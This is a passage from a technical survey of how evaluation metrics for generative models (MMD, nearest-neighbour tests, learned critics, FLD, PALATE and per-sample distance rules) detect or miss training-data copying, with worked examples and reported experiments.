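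The other extreme is a kernel so narrow that it equals 1 for identical images and 0 for all others. Let $T$ contain $n$ different images. A training image and a copycat's output are identical with probability $1/n$, as are two of the copycat's outputs, while two different members of $T$ are never identical. The usual unbiased estimate of MMD² leaves out comparisons of an image with itself, so on average it is $0-2/n+1/n=-1/n$ against $T$ and $+1/n$ against $H$, which shares no images with $T$. The negative score means that the copycat's outputs are closer to the training data than independent samples would be. A narrow kernel can therefore reveal copying, but the width of a Gaussian kernel is usually set to the median distance between images, which is far too wide to single out near-duplicates.

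### The one-nearest-neighbour test

The one-nearest-neighbour test uses individual images instead of averages. The tester pools equal numbers of real and generated images, then guesses that each image is the same kind, real or generated, as its nearest neighbour in the pool. The score is the share of correct guesses. If the two distributions match, the neighbour is equally likely to be of either kind, so the score is about 50%. If the generated images cluster apart from the real ones, the score approaches 100%.

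Suppose a generator reproduces every training image exactly once, and the real images in the pool are the training set. Each training image and its copy are then each other's nearest neighbours, so every guess is wrong and accuracy is 0%.

The test's accuracy doesn't fall that low for a copycat that draws training images at random with replacement. In $n$ draws, the copycat misses any particular training image with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which is close to $1/e$, or 37%. About 63% of the training images therefore have a copy in the pool, and the test can classify some of the other 37% correctly. It can also classify a copy correctly if the generator output the same image twice, because the copy's nearest neighbour may then be the other copy. If the test breaks ties at random, these effects raise its accuracy to about 30%.

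Large training sets cause a bigger problem because the test needs equal numbers of real and generated images, and testers often can't generate as many images as the training set contains. Meehan and colleagues had 50,000 MNIST training digits and generated 10,000, so they tested against a random 10,000 of the training digits. About four out of five copies would therefore have no original among those 10,000. By the same reasoning as before, a model that only reproduces training images should score about 45%, close to a perfect model's 50%. Among the kernel estimators of different widths that they tested, those that copied most had accuracies closest to 50%.

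Two faults can also offset each other in a single accuracy. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested four GANs against held-out images and found overall accuracies between 81% and 92%, with higher accuracy on the generated images than on the real ones in every case. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to mode collapse, because generated images that bunch together have each other as nearest neighbours. Since this bunching raises accuracy while copying lowers it, a generator that copies half of the training images once each and fills the rest of its output with unrealistic images that look alike would score about 44%, with ties broken at random. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the accuracies on real and generated images separately.

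### Adding a held-out set

We can compute each of these scores twice, once against training images $T$ and once against held-out images $H$. If a model copies, its output should be closer to $T$ than to $H$. Xu and colleagues tested this idea by building "generated" sets from real photographs of faces and bedrooms. They mixed training images with images from a separate held-out set, increased the share of training images step by step, and measured the gap between the score against validation images and the score against training images. The gap widened, as it should, for FID, MMD, the nearest-neighbour test and the Wasserstein distance (the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other), but not for the Inception Score or a close variant of it.

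Xu and colleagues then trained two GANs, DCGAN and WGAN, on celebrity photographs from CelebA. MMD and nearest-neighbour accuracy were almost the same on training and validation images, both with about 180,000 training images and with 2,000. The GANs overfitted only when the training set had ten images. They add that their GANs had difficulty memorizing even 50 images.

The result for 180,000 images is much weaker evidence than it looks, because each score compared only 2,000 generated images with 2,000 training images. If the GAN had only copied its training images, about 22 of the 2,000 generated images would have had their originals in the comparison. That would have lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy by about half a percentage point, which is less than it varies by chance. The result for 2,000 training images doesn't have this problem, because the comparison could include the whole training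 set.

Meehan and colleagues ran a harder test on "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane. They fitted kernel estimators to 2,000 training points, with widths from 0.001, where the model almost exactly copies the training points, to 10, where it smooths away nearly all their structure. They then drew 1,000 points from each model and compared them with training points. The likelihood was highest at a width of about 0.13. The Fréchet distance was effectively the same at that width and all smaller ones, and the precision and recall curves were nearly identical. Only nearest-neighbour accuracy fell as copying increased, and only slightly. The Fréchet result follows from the formula, because a kernel estimator's samples have the variance of the training points plus the square of the kernel width, which adds only 0.017 in each direction even at the best width.

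Meehan and colleagues also tried a three-sample test of whether generated points have a smaller MMD to $T$ than held-out points do. Its p-value stayed well above 0.5 at every width, so the test never came close to detecting copying. This seems to conflict with the widening MMD gap in Xu's experiment, perhaps partly because the amount of overlap differed. Xu's artificial sets could overlap with the training sample completely, while 1,000 random draws from 2,000 training points include only 39% of them. The kernel's width matters too, as the two extreme kernels show.

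Jiralerspong and colleagues measured how the gap between training and test FID changes with partial copying. They gradually replaced CIFAR-10 images from a strong generator, PFGM++, with training images, after applying the same distortion, such as a blur, to both. They used 10,000 images for both the training and the test comparison because FID is biased upwards in small samples, so sets of unequal size would produce a gap even without copying. As the share of copies grew, the gap oscillated, though it generally moved in the right direction. It was also small compared with ordinary differences in FID between models, which could exceed 60 points. The gap can reveal a generator that only copies, as Gulrajani's figures of 0.51 and 5.63 show, but it is a poor measure of partial copying.

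### Critics trained for the comparison

Gulrajani and colleagues give a general reason why so many scores favour the copycat. Suppose a score needs only $m$ generated images to be accurate, and we replace a good generator with a fixed list of $m^2$ of its images. If we draw $m$ images at random from the list, there are about $m^2/2$ pairs among them, and each pair matches with probability $1/m^2$, so the chance of any repeat is only about 39%. Without a repeat, the draws look exactly like a fresh sample from the generator. A score that is always accurate with $m$ images must therefore give the list and the generator nearly the same value. A training set is itself a list of samples from $P$, so if it has 50,000 images, any score that is accurate with about 224 generated images will give the copycat nearly the same value as $P$.

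A score that penalizes copying must therefore need a large sample from the model. The measure that Gulrajani and colleagues recommend is a neural network divergence, which trains a new network, the critic, to tell real images from generated ones. In its simplest form, the critic $f$ gives each image a number, and the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D(P,Q)=\max_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}f(y),$$

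where the maximum runs over all critics of a chosen architecture. If $f$ can be any function whose output changes no faster than its input, this is the Wasserstein distance. A critic resembles a GAN's discriminator, but it trains only after the generator is finished and has no influence on it.

Training the critic can use around ten million generated images. If the generator is a copycat that only reproduces 50,000 training images, each one appears hundreds of times, and the critic can learn to identify it. The critic can then separate the copycat's images from held-out images, which are not among the 50,000. Gulrajani and colleagues found a distance of 14.7 between the copycat's images and test images, compared with 12.9 for their GAN. The copycat's distance to the training images was almost zero because the two sets were the same. Of the scores they compared, only the critic's distance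 to test data ranked the GAN above the copycat.

The critic's capacity to memorize is also the method's main weakness. A critic that can memorize 50,000 copied images can also memorize a test set of 10,000 and learn to label exactly those images as real. It would then give a large distance even for a perfect generator. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), which used critics inside GAN training, shows this happening with a training set of 1,000 MNIST digits. The critic's losses on training and validation images diverged, so it no longer estimated the distance accurately. A learned critic therefore needs a large held-out set, ideally with some images reserved for measuring the distance after the critic has trained on the others.

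Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, used critics to test directly for overfitting. They split the training images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA in half and trained GANs on one half. Then they trained independent critics to separate generated images from that half, and others to separate them from the held-out half. If the generator overfitted, the distance to the held-out half should be larger. They varied the size of the GAN's discriminator from 8 to 256 channels and found no consistent gap between the two distances. On CIFAR-10, a gap appeared when both the discriminator and the critic had 8 channels, but it disappeared with a 64-channel critic on the same GAN. FID also differed little between training and test images.

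This is good evidence against widespread copying by those GANs, but Adlam and colleagues did not include a generator that copied on purpose, so it is unclear how much copying their critics would have caught. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) lists neural network divergences, along with the Inception Score and precision and recall, among the measures that are not robust to memorization. The paper requires a distance to keep falling as a model can generate more distinct images from the true distribution. The critic's size may explain the disagreement with Gulrajani and colleagues. A small critic can't memorize a long list of copied images, and Gulrajani and colleagues describe adding or removing layers to set the sample size at which a critic starts to overfit.

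A critic might also favour GANs whose discriminators resemble it. Gulrajani and colleagues cite an experiment that trained GANs with several discriminator objectives and scored each GAN with critics that used the same set of objectives. The critics' results largely agreed, which suggests that the bias is modest.

### Counting bins and duplicates

Some tests measure variety rather than distance. Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, divide the training set into bins with k-means and count the bins in which the shares of training and generated images differ significantly. They compare the shares in each bin with the two-proportion z-test that gave 2.7 in the earlier example of over-representation. At a significance level of 0.05, about one bin in twenty would differ by chance even if the model were perfect. A higher count means the model produces too many images of some kinds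 and too few of others.

The copycat passes because it puts the right share of images in every bin. Bins small enough to isolate single training images would reveal the copying, but the z-test needs at least 20 images per bin, so 10,000 held-out images allow at most 500 bins. With 500 bins and 50,000 training images, each bin holds about 100 training images, and the count doesn't distinguish copies of those 100 from new images of the same kind. Meehan and colleagues replaced the training shares with held-out ones and applied the test to their twenty MNIST VAEs. They found over- and under-represented bins at every model size, with slightly more in the smallest models, although their distance-based test had found copying only in the wide ones.

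Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?*, estimate how many different images a generator can make. Their test uses the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a generator chooses uniformly among $N$ images, a batch of $s$ images contains a repeat with probability of about

$$1-e^{-s(s-1)/2N}.$$

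The probability that a batch of $s$ images contains a repeat reaches one half when $s$ is about $1.18\sqrt{N}$. So if half of all batches of $s$ images contain a repeat, $N$ is about $0.72\,s^2$.

A GAN almost never outputs exactly the same image twice, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program picked out the most similar pairs in each batch of generated images, and a person judged whether each pair showed the same thing. For a standard GAN trained on CelebA, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. By the birthday-problem formula, that corresponds to about 115,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the dataset. Arora and Zhang concluded that well-known GANs learn distributions with fairly little variety.

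The estimate assumes that every image is equally likely. Suppose that a generator produces one particular face 10% of the time and a completely new face otherwise. A batch of 17 faces then contains a repeat more than half the time, and the formula gives about 200 distinct faces, even though the generator can produce an unlimited number. The result also depends on how similar two faces must be to count as duplicates, which a person has to decide.

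A small number of distinct images doesn't prove copying. A generator that copied at random from 50,000 training images would produce repeats in half of all batches of 264, but so would one that could make only 50,000 faces, all of them new. The test can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the training set. When Arora and Zhang looked up the training images nearest to their duplicates, the faces were different, which points to a lack of variety rather than memorization. A generator with varied output may still copy. If it copied a random training image 1% of the time and otherwise produced something new, a batch would need about 26,000 images to have an even chance of containing a repeat.

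Metrics meant to measure variety can also fail to do so. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of metrics, including the 2019 version of precision and recall, on artificial data for which they knew how a good metric should behave. Each pair had one metric for fidelity (how realistic the samples are) and one for diversity (how much of the real data they cover). The best fidelity metric passed nine of fourteen checks on whether a metric measures what it should, and the best diversity metric passed seven. All twelve metrics missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, probably because nearly all of them rely on Euclidean distance in the original coordinates, which the identical dimensions dominate. All six diversity metrics also failed a check for mode collapse, in which the real data formed two clusters and the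 synthetic data formed one broad cluster covering both.

Räisä and colleagues acknowledge that real data are more complicated than their examples and that an imperfect metric can still be useful. But they argue that a metric that fails in many simple cases is unlikely to do better in complex ones. None of their checks involved copying, so even a metric that passed all of them could give a perfect score to a model that copies its training data.

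### A few copies among many new samples

Most of these experiments used wholesale copying, but a trained model is more likely to copy only occasionally. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested occasional copying with audio and music instead of images. They replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of one sample with copies from the training set. They took features from three networks, VGGish and PANNs for audio and CLaMP 2 for written music. The table gives the average change in each score, in units of the score's standard deviation across independent samples of real data. Negative values mean that the copies made the two sets look more alike.

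| Features | Copies | MMD, narrow Gaussian | MMD, median width | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 1% | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| VGGish | 5% | −3.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| VGGish | 10% | −8.0 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| PANNs | 1% | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| PANNs | 5% | −3.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| PANNs | 10% | −6.8 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| CLaMP 2 | 1% | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| CLaMP 2 | 5% | −3.4 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
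| CLaMP 2 | 10% | −6.3 | −0.7 | −2.7 |

With the usual median kernel width, MMD hardly changed even when 10% of the sample was copied. With the narrow kernel, whose squared width was 0.05 times the median squared distance, it changed clearly when 5% was copied, and equally for exact and slightly altered copies. No score changed clearly at 1%. Every clear change was a decrease in distance, which would count as an improvement in a model's evaluation.

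Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also tried MMDAgg, a test that combines many kernels, and it flagged only 5 of 360 runs. This is unsurprising because MMDAgg tests whether two samples differ by more than chance, and copying makes them differ less. In a separate experiment, they added duplicates within one sample without copying anything from the other, and both MMDAgg and the narrow kernel flagged every run. Repeats within $G$ raise the last term of the MMD formula, while copies of $T$ raise the middle term, which is subtracted. A generator that repeats the same few training images does both, so the two effects partly cancel.

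Radzikowski and Modrzejewski describe the narrow kernel's response as sensitivity to duplication, not as a test for copying. The size of the response also depends on the duplicates already in the real data. When they removed about 3% of the pieces in the music collection as near-duplicates, the standard deviations of the narrow-kernel scores changed by a factor of up to 58. A threshold chosen on one collection would therefore be unreliable on another. They recommend a dedicated copying test with held-out data and its own calibration.

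## Estimating a density from the samples: feature likelihood divergence

The Parzen window gives every generated sample a bump of the same width and does not use the training set. Jiralerspong and colleagues designed the feature likelihood divergence (FLD) so that a model could not win by copying its training set. FLD also puts a bump on each generated sample, but it measures distance in feature space and uses the training images to fit a separate width for each bump. A sample that copies a training image gets a bump so narrow that it gives almost no probability to new images.

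### The four steps

1. Pass the images in $T$, $H$ and $G$ through a trained network $\phi$ with $d$ output features. The paper mostly uses DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled photographs and has 1,024 features.
2. Centre a Gaussian on each of the $m$ generated samples $g_j$, with its own width $\sigma_j$. The density of an image $x$ is then
$$q_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{N}(\phi(x);\,\phi(g_j),\,\sigma_j^2 I).$$
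3. Choose all the widths together so that they maximise
$$\sum_{t\in T}\log\big(q_\sigma(t)+L_t\big),$$
where $L_t$ is a small base likelihood that every training image receives whatever the widths are.
4. Average the log density over the held-out images and rescale it:
$$\mathrm{FLD}=-\frac{100}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\log q_\sigma(h)-C.$$

A lower score is better. The constant $C$ is the value an ideal generator would get, so a perfect model scores about 0. To estimate $C$, the tester splits the training set in two, treats one part as the generated set and fits the widths to the other. Jiralerspong and colleagues say the score ranges roughly from 0 to 100. Carpio, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Energy-Based Modeling of Binary Data with Hypernetworks*, add that the software first standardises each feature, and that the base likelihood affects only the fitting of the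 widths, not the final score.

### Why a copy costs likelihood

Take a single generated sample in one dimension, at distance $r$ from a single training point. The log density at the training point is

$$-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\log\sigma-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A narrower Gaussian has a higher peak, but its density falls faster with distance. The two effects balance at $\sigma=r$, so the best width is the distance from the generated sample to the training point (or $r/\sqrt d$ with $d$ features). With one feature, a held-out point one unit from the generated sample has a log density of −1.42 if $r=1$ and −4,996 if $r=0.01$.

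The penalty is far milder in a real mixture, because other samples can add density at the held-out point. Adding a second sample, also one unit from the held-out point but with a width of 1, raises the log density from −4,996 to −2.11, only $\log 2$ below what the second sample would give alone. In general, if a share $c$ of the samples are copies, the held-out log-likelihood is at most $-\log(1-c)$ below that of the other samples alone.

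FLD then divides this loss by the number of features. With 1,024 features, the loss adds at most 0.07 points to FLD when half of the samples are replaced with copies, and at most 0.45 when 99% are. The remaining samples also cover the data more thinly, which raises FLD further. But FLD should become very large only when hardly any new samples are left.

The base likelihood makes copies easier to detect, although it makes the fit less extreme for training images that no sample copies. Suppose that the lone sample at distance 0.01 from one training point is also one unit from a second training point. Without a base likelihood, the Gaussian has to cover both points, so its best width is 0.71 and the copy goes undetected. If the base likelihood gives every training point a density of 0.01, the Gaussian no longer has to cover the second point, and its best width falls to about 0.01. Jiralerspong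 and colleagues added the term because it helped the fit recover narrow widths when most of the samples were copies.

### Tests with planted copies

Jiralerspong and colleagues repeated the two-moons experiment in which the Fréchet distance had failed to detect copying. As the kernel estimator's width shrank, FLD fell, then rose once the samples came too close to the training points, while FID stayed low. *PTED* (Stone, 2026) reports the same pattern with 256 training points.

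With images, they measured overfitting by the generalization gap, which is the FLD computed on training images minus the FLD computed on held-out images. A negative gap indicates overfitting. In the experiment where the FID gap had oscillated, they mixed distorted copies of training images into PFGM++'s output. The FLD gap revealed the copies under every distortion, though less clearly under large ones. The distance-based test of Meehan and colleagues missed copies under the largest distortions, and under the others it detected them only when they made up a substantial share of the output.

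The gap is more sensitive than FLD because each copied training image contributes its own very high density. Halving the distance between a copy and the original raises the log density at the original by about $d\log 2$, or 69 points for that image. If 1% of the training images have such a copy, the average changes by 0.69 points. A few nearly exact copies can therefore produce as large a gap as a slight pull towards the training set across many samples.

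*PALATE* (Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues, 2025) tested FLD without the gap by mixing training images into the output of models for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. FLD stayed nearly flat over most of the range, then jumped as the share of training images approached 100%, where it became numerically unstable and reached about ten million. This pattern is expected from the logarithm. An ordinary-looking FLD is therefore weak evidence against copying, even copying that makes up most of the output.

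### Trained GANs, VAEs and diffusion models

Jiralerspong and colleagues scored samples from 23 model and dataset combinations, first with DINOv2 features and then with Inception features. FFHQ is a collection of face photographs.

| Data | Model | FLD, DINOv2 | Gap, DINOv2 | FLD, Inception | Gap, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LOGAN (GAN) | 18.94 | 0.18 | 6.07 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2-ada (GAN) | 6.86 | −0.09 | 1.13 | −0.02 |
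| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 5.58 | −0.23 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | PFGM++ (diffusion) | 4.58 | −0.35 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| FFHQ | Efficient-VDVAE (VAE) | 9.40 | −0.10 | 3.73 | −0.82 |
| FFHQ | StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 5.94 | −0.04 | 0.92 | −0.56 |
| FFHQ | StyleSwin (GAN) | 5.77 | −0.29 | 0.67 | −0.50 |
| FFHQ | LDM (diffusion) | 4.63 | −0.23 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 8.46 | −0.40 | −0.04 | −1.51 |
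| ImageNet | DiT-XL-2 (diffusion) | 1.98 | −0.99 | −0.50 | −1.94 |

With DINOv2 features, FLD ranks the models much as FID does. On CIFAR-10, PFGM++ has the best FLD but also the most negative gap, so choosing a model by FLD selects the one that overfits most as measured by the gap. Jiralerspong and colleagues call this overfitting benign because the model still fits held-out images well.

The small gaps are hard to interpret. Dziarmaga and colleagues recomputed them from the same public collection of samples, following the same procedure, and several CIFAR-10 values moved by about 0.1. The gap went from −0.09 to −0.20 for StyleGAN2-ada and changed sign for BigGAN-Deep, from −0.05 to 0.01. They also scored NVAE, a VAE, on CIFAR-10. Its gap of 0.19 gives no sign of overfitting, but its FLD of 22.87 was poor, and samples that far from all real images are unlikely to be much closer to the training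 set than to other real images.

Changing the feature network affects the results more than rerunning the code does. On FFHQ, the diffusion model LDM ranks first of nine models with DINOv2 and sixth with Inception. The VAE's gap is the fourth most negative with DINOv2 and the most negative with Inception. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL and PFGM++ show overfitting with one network and none with the other.

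With Inception features, some models score below zero on ImageNet, which would make them better than perfect. Jiralerspong and colleagues suspect this happens because Inception was trained on ImageNet and so responds differently to the training images. If so, part of the gap comes from Inception's own overfitting.

FLD also depends on which real images the samples are compared with. Carpio and colleagues generated cat images by generating compressed codes and decoding them. A diffusion model working directly on pixels had the lowest FLD against the original photographs, but their own method had the lowest against photographs that had been passed through their method's encoder and decoder.

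### Finding the copied samples

The fitted widths also give a score for each generated sample, the highest density that its Gaussian assigns to any training image:

$$O_j=\max_{t\in T}\mathcal{N}(\phi(t);\,\phi(g_j),\,\sigma_j^2 I).$$

A sample is "$\delta$-memorized" if $O_j$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. There is no universal value for $\delta$; Jiralerspong and colleagues suggest looking at the spread of the scores and inspecting the highest-scoring samples. On CIFAR-10, every model they examined this way had produced some near-copies, often of one car that appears several times in the training set. For PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL, they still found near-copies at the edge of the top 1% of scores.

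If each Gaussian is fitted only to its nearest training image, its width is $r/\sqrt d$ and $O_j$ depends only on $r$, so the samples are ranked by their distance to the nearest training image. In the full mixture the ranking can differ, because neighbouring Gaussians cover the training set together, but the user still has to decide when a sample is too close to the training images.

An earlier version of the method also reported the percentage of overfit Gaussians. *PDFed* (2024) defines this as the percentage of generated samples that give a higher log-likelihood to the training set than to the test set. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) found it unreliable. On artificial two-dimensional data, it was 89.7% for a copycat but 60.1% even for a perfect model. As a VAE's reconstructions of training faces became almost exact, the percentage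 rose only slightly. Across real CIFAR-10 models, it did not track the share of copied images.

Those results don't carry over to the generalization gap. Dziarmaga and colleagues later compared the gap with the same estimates of copying and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.63 across thirteen models. Thirteen models are too few to measure the correlation precisely.

### What a single number hides

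Blurred images, missing kinds of image and copying can each raise FLD. Jiralerspong and colleagues varied these faults in pairs and found that fidelity affected the score most, then diversity, then novelty, except when every sample was a copy. They argue that this order is reasonable because a model that sometimes copies is still useful if it also makes new images. Someone releasing synthetic patient records would need the reverse order, with novelty affecting the score most.

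FLD can also miss faults in diversity. Stone compared sets of 2,048 MNIST digits after altering one set in three ways. FLD reacted strongly to added noise. It did not respond when the zeros gradually disappeared, and it improved slightly when each image became a blend of two digits. Blending also improved FLD on CIFAR-10.

Both failures have a likely explanation. If zeros appear at a tenth of their proper rate, the log-likelihood of each held-out zero falls by up to $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. Zeros make up a tenth of the data, so the average loss is at most 0.23 nats, and dividing by MNIST's 784 pixels leaves 0.03 points. For blending, let $V$ be the average squared distance of an image from the mean image. The average squared distance between two unrelated images is $2V$, but between an image and the average of two others it is $1.5V$. Blends are therefore closer to held-out images than real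 images are, much like the k-means averages that scored best under the Parzen window.

Stone appears to have used raw pixels instead of a feature network, so these tests skipped the first step of FLD. Many of the FLD runs on MNIST also failed to return a number, probably because some pixels hardly vary. Using DINOv2 features, Jiralerspong and colleagues found that FLD did improve steadily as they included more of the CIFAR-10 classes. But when Dziarmaga and colleagues, who also used features, repeated 1,000 images from one class many times and left the other classes as they were, FLD barely changed. FLD can detect missing classes, but it is much less sensitive to classes in the wrong proportions, a fault called over-representation.

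### PALATE

Dziarmaga and colleagues propose replacing the density estimate with a ratio of two distances. Let $D_H$ be the squared MMD between the generated and held-out images, and $D_T$ the squared MMD between the generated and training images. Then

$$\mathrm{PALATE}=\frac{D_H}{D_H+D_T}.$$

A value above one half means the generated images are closer to the training set. The calculation uses DINOv3 features and leaves out generated images that are far from all real data. To also measure quality, Dziarmaga and colleagues average PALATE with a rescaled MMD to the held-out set and call the result $M_{\mathrm{PALATE}}$.

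An idealised case shows how the ratio responds to copying. Each set has $n$ images, and the kernel is so narrow that only identical images count as similar. The estimate of MMD used here includes each image's similarity to itself, so $D_H$ is $2/n$. If a share $c$ of the generated images are copies of different members of $T$, then $D_T$ is $2(1-c)/n$, and the ratio is $1/(2-c)$. It rises from 0.5 with no copies to 0.667 when half the generated images are copies and 1 when all are copies. The real kernel is wider, but $M_{\mathrm{PALATE}}$ still rose gradually in the mixing experiment where FLD stayed flat. It also worsened when one class was repeated, and it gave steadier results than FLD on small samples. At 30,000 samples, FLD ran out of memory on a graphics card where $M_{\mathrm{PALATE}}$ still ran.

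The advantage is less clear on trained models. PALATE's rank correlation with the estimated share of copied CIFAR-10 images was 0.65, about the same as the 0.63 for FLD's gap. Dziarmaga and colleagues also swapped the training set for test images that the models could not have memorized. The trends for PALATE and FLD's gap changed, as they should if the measures detect memorization. The trends for the other measures they tried stayed almost the same, which suggests that those measures were responding to something besides memorization.

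PALATE was between 0.4999 and 0.5018 for all 24 models tested, and above one half for 17 of them. Values this close to one half are expected, since even when 1% of the samples are copies, PALATE is only 0.5025 in the idealised case. But without an estimate of chance variation, they cannot show which models copy. The combined score, $M_{\mathrm{PALATE}}$, mixes several faults, as FLD does. It ranges from 0.26 to 0.39 across these models, and differences in PALATE contribute at most 0.001 to the differences between them, so the ranking depends almost entirely on image quality and diversity.

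## How near to a training example counts as a copy

The scores so far describe a whole batch of samples. Researchers also check individual samples more directly by printing a few generated images beside their nearest training images, so that readers can judge whether each pair looks alike.

### Looking at the neighbours

Theis and colleagues showed how easily a copy can pass this check. They cut the top-left 28 by 28 pixels from each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and used these crops as the training set. Then they moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels and cut new crops to stand in for slightly altered copies. In their examples, a shift of two pixels hardly changed the picture, but a different training image became the nearest one. This becomes more likely as the number of training images grows.

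A shifted copy of an image can be closer in pixel distance to a flat picture of the same average brightness than to the original. Let $v$ be the variance of the image's pixel values, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between pixels separated by the shift. Per pixel, the squared distance from the shifted copy is about $2v(1-\rho)$ to the original and $v$ to the flat picture. The flat picture is therefore closer when $\rho$ is below one half, as it can be for fine textures.

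Small grids can also miss copies by chance. If 1% of a model's output consists of copies, a grid of 20 random samples contains none 82% of the time.

Theis and colleagues suggest using a perceptual distance and showing several nearest neighbours for each sample. But they think that even then, comparing samples with their nearest neighbours can detect only "the starkest forms of overfitting". A model that can generate only a tiny fraction of all plausible images has overfitted even if none of its images resembles a training image, and this comparison can't detect that with any choice of distance.

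A histogram of distances covers every sample. In *SDFlow*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) generate time series and plot the distance from each one to its nearest real series, alongside the distances between real series and their nearest real neighbours. They offer the fact that the two histograms nearly coincide as support for "non-copying behavior". This is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, but a few copies would barely change the histogram's shape.

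### Rules for a single sample

Counting copies requires a rule for deciding from distances whether a generated sample is a copy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from the sample to its nearest and second-nearest training examples, and let $s$ be the distance from the nearest training example to its own nearest neighbour in the training set.

The simplest rule counts a sample as a copy if $d_1$ is below a fixed threshold $\tau$. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) chose $\tau$ from a histogram of $d_1$. For a diffusion model trained on 7,310 CIFAR-10 images, the histogram had one peak of near-copies and another of new images, and Pham put $\tau$ between them. For photographs of churches, Pham picked a much stricter value by eye so that it would work at every training-set size. If a model rarely copies, the histogram has no visible peak of near-copies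 to guide the choice.

A distance ratio avoids setting an absolute scale. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) counts a sample as memorized if $d_1^2\le c\,d_2^2$, for a chosen $c$ between 0 and 1. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) also uses a distance ratio to label the output of a diffusion model trained on 4,096 celebrity photographs. A common cutoff is one third, but applying it to squared distances is equivalent to a cutoff of about 0.58 on unsquared distances, which is a much looser rule.

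The authenticity score comes from Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*. They write the model distribution as a mixture,

$$Q=A\,Q'+(1-A)\,\delta_\epsilon,$$

where $\delta_\epsilon$ outputs training examples with a little Gaussian noise, $Q'$ is the distribution of all other samples, and $A$ is the authenticity. To estimate $A$, the score counts a sample as copied if $d_1<s$, meaning that the sample is nearer to a training example than any other training example is.

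The table applies the rules to five invented samples, with a fixed threshold of 1 and a ratio cutoff of one third on plain distances.

| Sample | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $s$ | Threshold | Ratio | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered copy | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | copy | copy | copy |
| Slightly altered copy of an image stored twice | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 | copy | new | new |
| Heavily altered copy | 3 | 7 | 7 | new | new | copy |
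| New image in a dense region | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | copy | new | new |
| New image near an outlier | 5 | 8 | 9 | new | new | copy |

Both the ratio and authenticity miss copies of images that are duplicated in the training data, because the duplicate makes $d_2$ and $s$ small. This gap is serious because models are especially prone to reproduce duplicated images. The fixed threshold catches these copies, but it also flags new images wherever real ones are crowded together, as plain handwritten 1s are. A training example far from all others has a large $s$, so authenticity flags any image in the wide empty space around it, even a new one. Every rule classifies the heavily altered copy and the new image near an outlier the same way, so someone would have to look at them to tell them apart.

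Authenticity flags every sample that the ratio rule flags at a cutoff of one third, and some that it doesn't. By the triangle inequality, $d_2$ is at most $d_1+s$, so a sample with $d_1$ below a third of $d_2$ must have $d_1$ below half of $s$. With squared distances and the same cutoff, the ratio rule would also flag the heavily altered copy in the table.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* uses a fourth rule, the calibrated distance, which divides $d_1$ by the average distance from the nearest training example to that example's $k$ nearest neighbours. With $k=1$ and a threshold of 1, this is the authenticity rule. A larger $k$ makes the rule resistant to duplicates. If the image stored twice has 49 other neighbours at distance 6, then with $k=50$ the calibrated distance of its altered copy is 0.085, almost the same as the 0.083 without the duplicate. This stops working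 once an image has about as many duplicates as $k$.

Authenticity also flags many samples from a model that copies nothing. The rule flags a sample when it and its nearest training example are each other's nearest neighbours. For points scattered evenly over a plane, this happens with probability 0.62, the area of one circle divided by the area covered by two equal circles that pass through each other's centres. A perfect model should therefore score about 38%, even though its authenticity is 100% by the definition of $A$. Stein and colleagues measured 41% in a two-dimensional experiment.

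Alaa and colleagues propose using the authenticity score to filter out inauthentic samples, and they demonstrate this on synthetic records of COVID-19 patients. But when Stein and colleagues scored real CIFAR-10 test images as though a model had generated them, only 72% counted as authentic, so the filter would have discarded the other 28%.

### Pixels or features

Pixel distance reliably finds only near-exact copies. A feature network can place a shifted or recoloured copy close to its original, but it may also place two different photographs of the same kind of object close together. Stein and colleagues ran a small search for copies using DINOv2. On the more complex datasets, the matches came mostly from classes whose training images looked extremely similar to each other, so it was unclear whether the models had copied anything.

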